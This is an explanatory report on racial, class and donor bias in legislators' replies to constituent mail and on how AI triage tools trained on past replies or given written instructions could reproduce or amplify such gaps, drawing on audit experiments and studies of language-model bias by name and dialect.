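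The same review cites Pfaff and colleagues (2021), who found that American officials respond less to religious minorities, much as they do to racial minorities. Women may have a slight advantage over men in the United States. The three-country experiment found no gender effect. However, *Does Non-Localness Affect MPs' Levels of Responsiveness?* (2024), a British study of similar COVID-19 emails, found that MPs who were not from the constituency they represented took the sender's party and gender into account, while local MPs treated senders alike.

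### Supporters, opponents and real constituents

Telling an MP "I support your party" also raised the chance of a reply by about 6 percentage points in the three-country experiment, compared with mentioning no party. The experiment didn't test how declared opponents would fare, because Schakel and colleagues thought it unrealistic for someone to say they opposed the MP's party in an email about something else.

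The best British evidence on whether disagreement over an issue affects who gets a reply comes from real constituents. *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents* (Bischof, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The researchers needed pairs of people who lived in the same constituency, held opposite views on an issue, and were both willing to send their MP a standard letter saying so. They hired students as "ambassadors" to recruit fellow students, at £2 per completed survey. Students agreed with each other more than expected, so the ambassadors also approached their families and people in their home towns. With each writer's consent, the researchers opened an email account in that person's name, sent the letter and collected the reply. In total, they sent 624 emails from 291 people to 102 MPs on nine issues.

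The researchers had expected MPs to favour writers whose views matched their party's policy, but *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026) reports little evidence that they did. Agreement also did not change whether MPs stressed themselves or their party in their replies. The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026) adds that replies were no different in marginal seats, and that American studies have found that agreement does matter. The fieldwork was done in 2018 and 2019, before a dispute over whether such studies might be a contempt of the House of Commons.

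The House also reports that 63 percent of MPs sent holding replies, which acknowledge a message without answering it, and only 46 percent sent substantive replies. An experiment that counted every response as a success would have made these offices look much more helpful than they were.

Using real constituents solves a practical problem as well as an ethical one. MPs' offices check addresses before they answer, and many of the 102 MPs first sent an automatic message saying so. Real constituents can pass that check, but the invented senders in the three-country experiment often couldn't. However, researchers can't assign a real person a different name or ethnicity. They could keep the letters' wording the same and compare opposing opinions, but they would need an invented sender to test whether the same writer would do better as Jake than as DeShawn.

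### Donors and who takes the meeting

The effect of money is harder to study because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, addressed this problem in an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 US House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members and discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had given to political campaigns. The group described them as "local campaign donors" in 64 requests, chosen at random, and as "local constituents" in the other 127. It did not say whom they had given to.

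These requests were for meetings rather than replies, but an office has to ration both. The table shows the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone of at least the rank shown, and p is the probability that donors would do at least this much better if the description made no difference.

| Rank of the person offered | Constituents | Donors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
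| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Donor groups were more than three times as likely as constituent groups to meet somebody senior (12 of 64, against 7 of 127), though they were not clearly more likely to get a meeting at all. The numbers are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Offices might also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious about the bill.

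This means two people can both get answers to their letters and still be treated very differently. If a triage tool sent donors' letters to the chief of staff and everyone else's to an intern, the reply rates could be identical. An audit study that counted only replies would miss the difference.

### What else a name gives away

Most of these experiments rely on names, and people also read class into a name, as the earlier work on DeShawn and Jake suggested. The problem is worse when one name has to stand for a whole group. Gell-Redman and colleagues used only "Jamal Wilkerson" for black senders, and they acknowledge that the name may have been too weak a signal, which would shrink the gap they measured. Something other than ethnicity about their one Asian name could also have made offices less likely to reply. Using three names per group, as Rivera-Burgos and Rubio did, reduces the risk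 that one odd name drives the result, but it doesn't help if all three suggest the same class.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. Rivera-Burgos and Rubio argue that it isn't, because assumptions about a person's class or religion are part of being treated as a member of an ethnic group, so an experiment that removed them would measure something that rarely happens in real life. The opposing view is that an office can't fix a problem it has misdiagnosed. If staff are actually reacting to a suspicion that the writer is poor, training them about race may not help.

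Schakel and colleagues stated the sender's occupation, which left the office with less to guess. They found a class effect but almost no ethnicity effect. The American evidence doesn't suggest that the reply gaps there are partly about class, since officials don't seem to treat openly working-class senders much worse. No study of American legislators has yet varied both the sender's occupation (lawyer or cleaner) and name (black, Latino or white) on a large enough scale to settle the question.

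### Easy questions and first replies

Almost all of these requests were easy to answer. An office can explain how to track a bill or apply for an internship with a link and two lines of text. Gell-Redman and colleagues included two harder messages, which asked for help with the local government or for a contact about a problem with a state agency. Offices were 4 percentage points less likely to answer these than the requests for information. The researchers assigned the requests at random, so the difference is fairly reliable, and it is some evidence against the idea that offices put people in difficulty first. However, the harder messages were vague, which may have made them seem not worth the effort.

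The gap between white and minority senders appeared for both kinds of request, so offices were not ignoring minority senders only to avoid more work. But neither message came close to real casework, since an invented constituent has no documents to send and no case to pursue. The experiment therefore had to end at about the point where an office would start casework.

Measures of quality help a little, though each score still covers only one email. In Europe, only 15 percent of emails scored 3 or 4 out of 4. Class and party mainly affected whether an answer came and how quickly, with weaker and statistically uncertain effects on its length and content. A prompt note asking the woman whose disability payments stopped in April to fill in a form would count as a success in most of these experiments, whether or not anyone then rang the Social Security Administration.

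## A ranking trained on past replies

Correspondence databases record who wrote and whether the office replied, which is much the same information that audit studies collect. In a hypothetical office with five years of this mail on file, a vendor trains a model on it to predict the chance that the office would reply to each new message. Staff start with the highest-scoring message and work down the list until they run out of time. The training label is whether each old letter got a reply, and it takes almost no work to produce because nobody has to reread the mail.

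A model trained on past replies will tend to copy whatever pattern the staff followed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on its past admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and a medical journal remarked that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

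A model trained on the same file can also produce a larger or smaller gap than the staff's, depending on what it predicts and how the office uses its scores.

### When the letters are identical

Suppose the office has answered 60.5 percent of letters from senders with names like Jake Mueller and 55.3 percent of identical letters from senders with names like DeShawn Jackson, the rates Butler and Broockman found when the email named no party. A well-trained model given the names will score every Jake letter at 0.605 and every DeShawn letter at 0.553. Both scores are accurate, but staff who sort by them will reach every Jake letter before the first DeShawn letter.

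Suppose 100 Jake letters and 100 DeShawn letters arrive. Working by hand, staff would answer about 61 of the Jake letters and 55 of the DeShawn letters, or 116 in all. If they instead answer the 116 letters with the highest scores, they answer all 100 Jake letters and 16 DeShawn letters. The reply gap grows from 5 points to 84, even though what the model learned about the office is accurate.

Sorting causes this jump because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores how close they were. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the same effect with photographs of health workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If two-thirds of the training photos are labelled "nurse" and nothing else distinguishes nurses from doctors, a model that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse, while a model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time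 will keep the original proportions. Similarly, an office that chose letters by lottery, giving each its predicted chance of a reply, would keep its old rates of 60.5 and 55.3 percent.

Glickman and Sharot measured this kind of growth in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it leaned by only 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it chose "sad" every time, because the lean was the only pattern to learn. A model trained on replies to identical letters is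 in much the same position, since only the sender's name helps predict who got a reply.

### When the letters differ

Most letters differ in content, and a serious problem can outweigh a small disadvantage from a name. One way to estimate this disadvantage is to assume that staff act as if each letter had a priority score and answer those above a cutoff, and that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for both groups. The 60.5 percent reply rate for Jake letters then puts the cutoff 0.27 standard deviations below their average, and the 55.3 percent rate for DeShawn letters puts it 0.13 below theirs. DeShawn letters therefore score about 0.13 standard deviations lower on average.

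Suppose a model learns these priorities perfectly, and the office gets busier and raises its cutoff. The table shows how many letters staff would still read from each group.

| Jake letters above the cutoff | DeShawn letters above the cutoff | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 55.3% | 5.2 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 25.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 7.9% | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.70 |

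At the 10 percent cutoff, the number of DeShawn letters that lose out because of the gap has fallen from 52 in every 1,000 to 21, but DeShawn's chance has fallen from 91 percent of Jake's to 79 percent. The disparity has shrunk by the first measure and grown by the second, so a claim that AI "amplifies" bias means little unless it names a measure. AI reproduces a gap if it leaves the gap the same size as the staff's own on the stated measure, and amplifies it if it makes the gap larger.

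The comparison also has to hold the workload constant. If staff applied the same priorities by hand and had time for only the top 10 percent of Jake letters, they would also read 7.9 percent of DeShawn letters. The perfect model in this example only reproduces the staff's gap, and the ratio changes because time is short.

A real model would do worse, because it can't learn everything that affected past replies, such as who was on duty or how busy the day was. If the text explains only a quarter of the variation in staff priorities, the model's scores have half the spread, but the name DeShawn still lowers them by the same amount, so the shift doubles to 0.27 standard deviations. With a cutoff that lets staff read 10 percent of Jake letters, they now read only 6.1 percent of DeShawn letters. On both measures, the model amplifies the gap compared with staff working by hand under the same pressure.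 The exact figures depend on the bell curve, but a name still counts for more when the model can learn less from the letters themselves.

### When the ranking shapes its own training data

Once staff follow the ranking, it influences which letters get replies, and those replies are used in the next round of training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, calls this a model feedback loop. If a letter scores low and nobody reaches it, the database shows no reply, and the next model learns that similar letters go unanswered.

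Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple equation for repeated retraining. Applied to the reply gap, it becomes:

next gap = staff's own gap + β × current gap

β measures how strongly the ranking affects replies, and is zero if staff ignore the ranking. Suppose the staff's own gap is 5.2 points and β is 0.5. The gap rises to 7.8 points after one round and 9.1 after two, and levels off at 10.4, twice what staff would produce alone. If staff then stop favouring Jake, the gap halves every round. If β is 1, the gap stays the same after staff stop favouring Jake. If they don't stop, it grows by 5.2 points a round until one group's reply rate reaches 0 or 100 percent.

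Hardt's main result is that retraining settles on the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. This holds even when the model's influence is strong, as long as training penalises large scores heavily enough. Hardt's example of a stable signal is the quality of a video. But a staff member's prejudice doesn't depend on the model either, so if it persists, retraining will settle on it along with the merits of the letters. In the simplest version of Hardt's model, the penalty shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, which prevents runaway growth but leaves their order unchanged.

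A strict cutoff adds another problem, because the office learns nothing about letters it never reads. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two areas, favouring the area with more recorded crime. If a visit turns up crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but doesn't end it. The loop ends when the model gives less weight to crimes discovered in areas the police visit often.

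An office could adopt that correction by reading a random 1 in 20 of the letters below the cutoff and counting each one 20 times in training. Without a sample like this, the office has no data on those letters to reweight.

Letters that staff judge without seeing a score also limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto's theory covers a model that adds at most δ to the bias in its training data. If each round brings m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total increase in bias stays below δ × (m + k)/m, however often the model is retrained. With 200 letters judged by staff and 800 by the model in each round, that limit is five times δ. The limit applies only to bias added on top of the staff's own gap, which remains.

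The limit also assumes that staff judgement stays independent, and it may not. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a new group of people saw the biased network's answer after giving their own. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50 percent to 61 percent by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise. Judging faces in half a second is very different from reading a letter about benefits, so the effect may not be the same size for letters.

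### A health-care score that predicted cost

The best-documented parallel comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the score was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost is easy to find in insurance records, and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

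The score predicted its label well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3 percent.

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above it for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. The simulation used data on how sick people turned out to be, which no model can have in advance, so it is a better measure of the problem than of what a new model could achieve.

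The researchers also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Under the old label, Black patients in the manufacturer's national data had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced that gap by 84 percent, to 7,758.

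Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Past replies are a poor guide to who needs a reply, much as medical costs are a poor guide to who is ill, because staff reply to letters that are easy to answer as well as to letters that matter. In Gell-Redman and colleagues' experiment, offices favoured requests for information over requests for help. A model trained on those replies would rank people who need help below people who want information.

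### Labels an office could use instead

Changing the label can even reverse a bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove this for police searches in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, and the logic extends to mail. Suppose the model predicts whether a letter turned out to be a serious case, and learns only from letters that staff took up. Biased staff take up a DeShawn letter only when something makes it look exceptional, perhaps a worrying phone call that was never recorded in the file. The DeShawn letters they take up are therefore serious unusually often, so the model learns to rank DeShawn letters higher, and this effect grows with the staff's bias.

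An office shouldn't count on this reversal, because it requires staff to act on information the model lacks and to record seriousness fairly once they take up a case. It also disappears if someone fills in the database's many blanks by marking every unanswered letter "not serious", an easy mistake. The model then reproduces the bias, as it does when it predicts replies.

Outcomes can also mislead because they reflect the help people received. If caseworkers quickly fix most stopped benefit payments, the records will show that people with stopped payments were soon fine, and a model trained on those records may rank the next such letter low. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. If the aim is to predict what happens without help, one remedy is to train only on people who got none, provided they are otherwise comparable with the rest.

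A chatbot asked to build the ranking may miss this. Zhang and Coston had 11 language models write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. With no hint about the problem, the five newest models handled it correctly in 23 percent of answers for child welfare, 2 percent for health care and 78 percent for employment. In 57 percent of the child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't solve it. A simple description of how past decisions affect outcomes was usually enough for these newer models, so staff should include one in their request.

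The table sets out some labels for casework.

| Label | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Got a reply | What staff chose to answer | Carries over their reply gap |
| Became a case | Problems staff took up | Misses people who never sent the paperwork |
| Sender wrote again | People still waiting | Misses people who gave up |
| Agency corrected an error | Problems the office could fix | Known only for cases staff opened |
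| Caseworker's rating of urgency, with names hidden | Need, as a caseworker sees it | Takes time, and other sender cues remain |

The last is probably the best starting point. Caseworkers would rate a random sample of old letters, including ones nobody answered. At three minutes each, 1,000 letters would take 50 hours. Policy letters need a separate label, because urgency is a poor way to choose between opinions.

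### Why deleting names is not enough

Deleting names would fix the example with identical letters, because nothing else separates the two groups. But ordinary letters contain other clues about the sender, such as a mention of a visa. The health-care score showed a large racial bias even though its developers had left race out of the data.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested deletion on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They altered the admission scores to favour men and trained models to predict the altered scores from the applications. With the largest alteration, which raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount on a 4-to-20 scale, almost no women remained in the top 20 percent.

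The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other gendered words. Given one man's application and one woman's, a model could still identify the woman's about 81 percent of the time, down from more than 99 percent before the removal. A model trained on mail without names could likewise pass a paired-letter test that changes only the name and still rank one group's letters lower because of how its members tend to write or what they write about.

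Isley and colleagues had more success when they chose which information to keep. They and the admissions staff drew up 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and a language model scored every application on each one. They then trained a second model on the same biased labels, using only those scores as input. It showed almost no bias when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender, and women's share of the top group stayed fairly steady.

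An office could do the same with criteria such as an approaching deadline or lost income. But experts need time to draw up the list, and past bias can still distort how much each criterion counts. If staff have long neglected immigration cases, the model will learn to give visa problems little weight, whoever has them.

### Instructions instead of past replies

An office can also rank letters without using its reply history. It could give a general language model written instructions, such as to put first anyone who may lose income, housing or medical care within two weeks. Because the model doesn't learn from the office's replies, it can't copy the office's own gap in replies to Jake and DeShawn. Training doesn't create a feedback loop either, unless someone later trains the model on the results or adds past decisions to the instructions as examples.

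The cutoff arithmetic still applies whatever causes the difference in scores. A language model may have learned associations with names and dialects from its training text. The instructions can also create a gap, for instance if they specify only "urgent" letters and the model scores angry wording as urgent.

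## How language models treat names and dialects

If an office has a language model rank its mail from written instructions rather than from its old replies, the ranking still depends on how the model treats different writers. Researchers study this much as Butler and Broockman studied legislators. They give a model the same message under different names, or in a different dialect, and compare the results. No published test on constituent mail has turned up, so the evidence comes from models that assess patients in pain, requests for money, consumer complaints and job applications.

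Changing only a name usually has little effect on the score a current model gives, but changing how the person writes can have more. In the one experiment that varied both names and reasons for needing help, the reasons mattered far more.

### Names on the newest models

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had 17 language models, some at more than one setting, assess patients in pain. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers changed only the patient's race and sex in each case, either stating them or suggesting them with a first name and pronouns. Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose.

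The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient. With that many, some differences will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple testing, and no difference remained significant. On the 50 cases, the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points. The opioid decisions are less certain, with gaps of up to about 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. Six differences remained significant under a looser correction applied to each model separately. All six favoured black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race.

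The choice of model mattered far more. One model recommended the high dose for the white man in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent. If triage tools vary as much, two offices using different software could treat the same letter very differently, whoever sent it.

In a smaller study by Young and Matthews, which used two names per group, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one white male name, Greg Baker. Other patients averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh, the other white male name. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the researchers might have reported a racial bias that may not have been there.

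In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on fictional job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files by priority. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Job applicants with black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and the two groups' chances of making the shortlist differed by 0.2 percentage points.

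A null result is useful only if the experiment could have detected a gap large enough to matter. The reply rates from 2008 imply that staff ranked DeShawn's letters about 0.13 standard deviations below Jake's in priority. When models rated files one at a time, Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations. When models ranked files, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.07 for job applications, 0.12 for credit files and 0.21 for emergency patients. The scales aren't quite comparable, but a gap like the one in 2008 would probably have shown up in every test except the ranking of emergency patients, which is unfortunately the task most like triaging an inbox.

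Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models favoured white, popular, older and less stereotypically male names. Gender made the most difference and race the least. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) is closer to an office's work because it tested how models label text. It covered 19 models between January and March 2026 and found that their labels were stereotyped in broadly the same direction.

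*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models on explanations for mathematics and science students in India and the United States. After correction, 209 of its 928 comparisons between student profiles were significant. These profiles combined several traits, so the result is weaker evidence about names alone.

Differences between the tasks explain some of this disagreement. A model choosing between two names has little other information to use, while a model reading a patient's file has a lot. In the pain study, the clinical case accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the variation in each model's ratings. A name is therefore likely to matter most when letters are short, vague or nearly identical.

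Experiments on replies to library users are closer to drafting than to ranking. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), three small models answered questions from invented library users, and the researchers trained other programs to guess each user's race from the answer. The programs did not do significantly better than chance in any of the 18 tests. An earlier study, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), covered six models and found one small exception, Llama 3.1, from whose answers a program guessed correctly 18.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. Using models to answer routine questions seems fairly safe, at least as far as names go.

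Older models did worse on some of these tests. Young and Matthews took their 50 cases from a 2021 dataset whose creators had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences in how they treated people by race and gender. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko used 42 prompt templates in *What's in a Name?* (2024) to ask models for advice about people with different names. According to Young and Matthews, names associated with black women got the worst outcomes.

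But the direction of bias already varied in 2024. Gaebler and colleagues changed names and pronouns in applications for teaching jobs and found that 11 models rated women and ethnic minorities somewhat higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports the researchers' warning that developers trying to remove bias may have overcorrected, which could cause other problems.

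### Rating letters and ranking them

A triage tool can score each letter as it arrives or compare a batch of letters and rank them. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that this choice could change which group a model favoured. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, modelled on crowdfunding appeals, and gave them to 14 models. Of the texts used in all these experiments, these requests are the most similar to a constituent's letter asking for help.

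When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, black claimants scored 0.09 points above white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 above and Asian claimants 0.05 above. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below, a gap that could be due to chance, and black claimants ranked about the same as white claimants.

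These effects are small. Lukk's overall measure of demographic bias, which averages the gaps between groups regardless of direction, ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations across the 14 models. If an office read 10 percent of one group's letters, a shift of 0.08 would lead it to read 8.7 percent of the other group's, on the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for Jake and DeShawn. The gap in legislators' replies to Jake and DeShawn corresponded to 7.9 percent. If these results carried over to mail, even the most biased of the 14 models would produce a smaller gap than the legislators' offices did.

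Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and emergency care, and didn't find it. They did find that a candidate's place in the list had an effect comparable to that of demographics, which Young and Matthews wrongly summarise as an effect of rating versus ranking. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that list order mattered more. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, also found that most models tended to favour the first candidate listed when choosing someone for a good outcome.

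When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's requests to their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but either could have been due to chance. This may be because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Allowing ties made a large difference in *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), which had nine models compare pairs of résumés from equally qualified applicants. When the models had to pick a winner, they usually picked whichever résumé came first, and résumés suggesting a minority background appeared to win only 39 percent as often as those suggesting an Anglo one. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the gap disappeared.

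When staff read only the letters ranked above a cutoff and tied letters fall on both sides of it, the software's default order determines which of them get read. Breaking ties at random would at least give those senders an equal chance.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret ties. In another part of Lukk's experiment, the models divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may detect an obvious test of bias and adjust their answers.

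Vohra and Ravikiran's results complicate that explanation. Their models tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood just as often as candidates who differed only in race. When asked what the request was for, the models described both kinds of comparison as a test of bias 89 percent of the time. The ties may be the right answer for otherwise identical files. Either way, a paired-letter test that gives the model both versions together could miss gaps that appear in ordinary mail.

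### Dialect and writing style

Most of these experiments use names, and a good result for names may not apply to other signs of identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several signs of race in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race with a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation with a chatbot, or African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar. They measured how each sign changed the answers of GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

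Different cues for the same race had an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean they changed the answers in exactly the same pattern. Dialect matched the other cues least, at 0.49. When the researchers used the same kind of cue for black and white users, the correlation was 0.98. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it was supposed to signal.

Which group did better depended on the cue in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic. About a third of the time, a researcher who used only one cue would have reached the opposite conclusion from the one most other cues supported. Names usually suggested little or no racial gap, while dialect and direct statements often suggested one. An office that tested its tool with only the names DeShawn and Jake could easily conclude that the tool had no problem.

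Dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't connect it with race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo to guess the race of people writing in the dialect, it never answered "black". But its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Its outcomes for black users ranged from 8 percent below those for white users to 8 percent above, depending on the topic. A measure of sentence length and word difficulty also predicted the answers in all nine combinations. This suggests a risk for anyone who writes plainly or with difficulty, whatever their ethnicity.

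A language model translated the prompts for the dialect experiment, although a native speaker checked them. Constituents might also write more formally to a legislator than to a chatbot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dialect can change a model's answer than of how much it would change the ranking of real letters.

Hofmann and colleagues drew attention to dialect in this field in 2024. As Lukk describes their work, models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly but associated very negative ones with African American English. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, seemed to widen the difference. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, add that the models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose posts used the dialect. They also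 cite older research in which models detected hate speech less accurately in the dialect. An office that uses a model to screen out abusive mail should check for that problem, because a wrongly blocked letter would never be ranked.

Complaints from the public are closer to casework. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) took real complaints about financial companies from a US government database and rewrote them in the styles of different kinds of people. When language models decided the remedies, complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people got slightly but reliably better ones.

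A larger problem was that changing a complaint's wording often changed how much money it received. Little of this variation was related to group, so group averages would hide it. For a constituent near the cutoff, wording could decide whether anyone reads the letter, even if every group did equally well overall. Rewriting all the complaints in a standard style narrowed some gaps between groups and reversed others, but individual decisions remained unstable.

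Kearney and colleagues used people's real writing instead of rewritten text. They took 8,011 chatbot conversations by 1,396 people and added the same factual question to the end of each. Both models they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for American government benefits, even though the question gave the same facts. In some subjects, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between black and white users, or between women and men.

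Those conversations differed in more than style, and some people may have stated their identity in them. Most of the black participants were from Africa, so the racial results are hard to apply to black Americans. Tonneau and colleagues used the same collection and found that conversation history produced little racial gap on average, so many of the shifts may cancel out across questions, though they would still matter to an individual. An office would create much the same situation if it gave its model a constituent's past letters along with the new one.

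### What a letter reveals without a name

The table gives some ways the rest of a letter could affect its score once the name is hidden.

| Part of the letter | What it may suggest | How it could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect and grammar | Ethnicity, region, schooling | The model scores an informal account as less serious |
| Fluency | A first language other than English | The model misses the main request in a confusing sentence |
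| Another language | Country of origin | A translation drops a deadline |
| Address | Local income and ethnic make-up | The software can't match a shelter's address to the district |
| The problem itself | Age, disability, immigration status | The instructions put benefit problems above visa problems |

Chen and Xiao tested how well nine language models could infer an applicant's background from a résumé without a name. They wrote 620 versions for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and changed only a final section on interests and community work. Overall, the models identified the correct background 75.7 percent of the time. Every model got it right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69 percent depending on the model.

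Yet any common difference between the models' suitability scores for Anglo and minority applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models shortlisted everyone, so the yes-or-no decisions could hardly have shown a gap. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also found that models could recover identity from anonymised German résumés, but it warns against treating that as proof of discrimination. A model has to detect some sign of identity before it can treat people differently because of it, but it may detect the sign without acting on it.

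Addresses need particular care because offices use them to confirm that a sender lives in the district, but a standard statistical method can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared this method with language models on voter records from Florida and North Carolina. The older method was right for 68.2 percent of people and the best language model for 84.7 percent, rising to 86.7 percent with details such as party registration. An office could check the address first and give the ranking model only the result, "in district" or "not in district".

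There is less evidence on language. Young and Matthews describe a test of emergency triage in which a patient's language caused no harmful change in priority. That result may not apply to constituent mail, because a note saying that a patient speaks Spanish is very different from a letter written in Spanish.

### How people explain their trouble

In Lukk's experiment, the story behind a request mattered several times as much as the name on it. The models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as being laid off, than to people whose own choices had led to it. People who blamed a stigmatised cause such as drinking got a further $691 less, but they got $795 more if they said they had started treatment. These differences were consistent across models, and Lukk notes that they match how people judge who deserves welfare.

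An office may not want to rank its mail that way. The woman whose disability payments stopped in April might write that she missed a review because she was drinking, while someone else writes that the agency lost their file. Both have lost their income, and the woman may need a caseworker more, but a model that has learned to favor people who aren't at fault could rank her lower. Instructions that define urgency by what the person could lose, and by when, might help, though Lukk didn't test them.

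In their review, Young and Matthews describe similar problems in emergency triage. In one study, a single sentence of stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. Another study compared the priorities models assigned with patients' later outcomes. It found that mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority, while race and insurance status did not. Removing such details from constituent mail would be a poor solution, since homelessness can be the reason a letter is urgent.

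Young and Matthews' earlier triage study found that changing a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. Some of that is probably noise, since research they cite found that six models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of their decisions when given the same prompt again. The lower figures for gender are therefore no larger than the effect of repeating the prompt, but the highest are harder to explain as noise.

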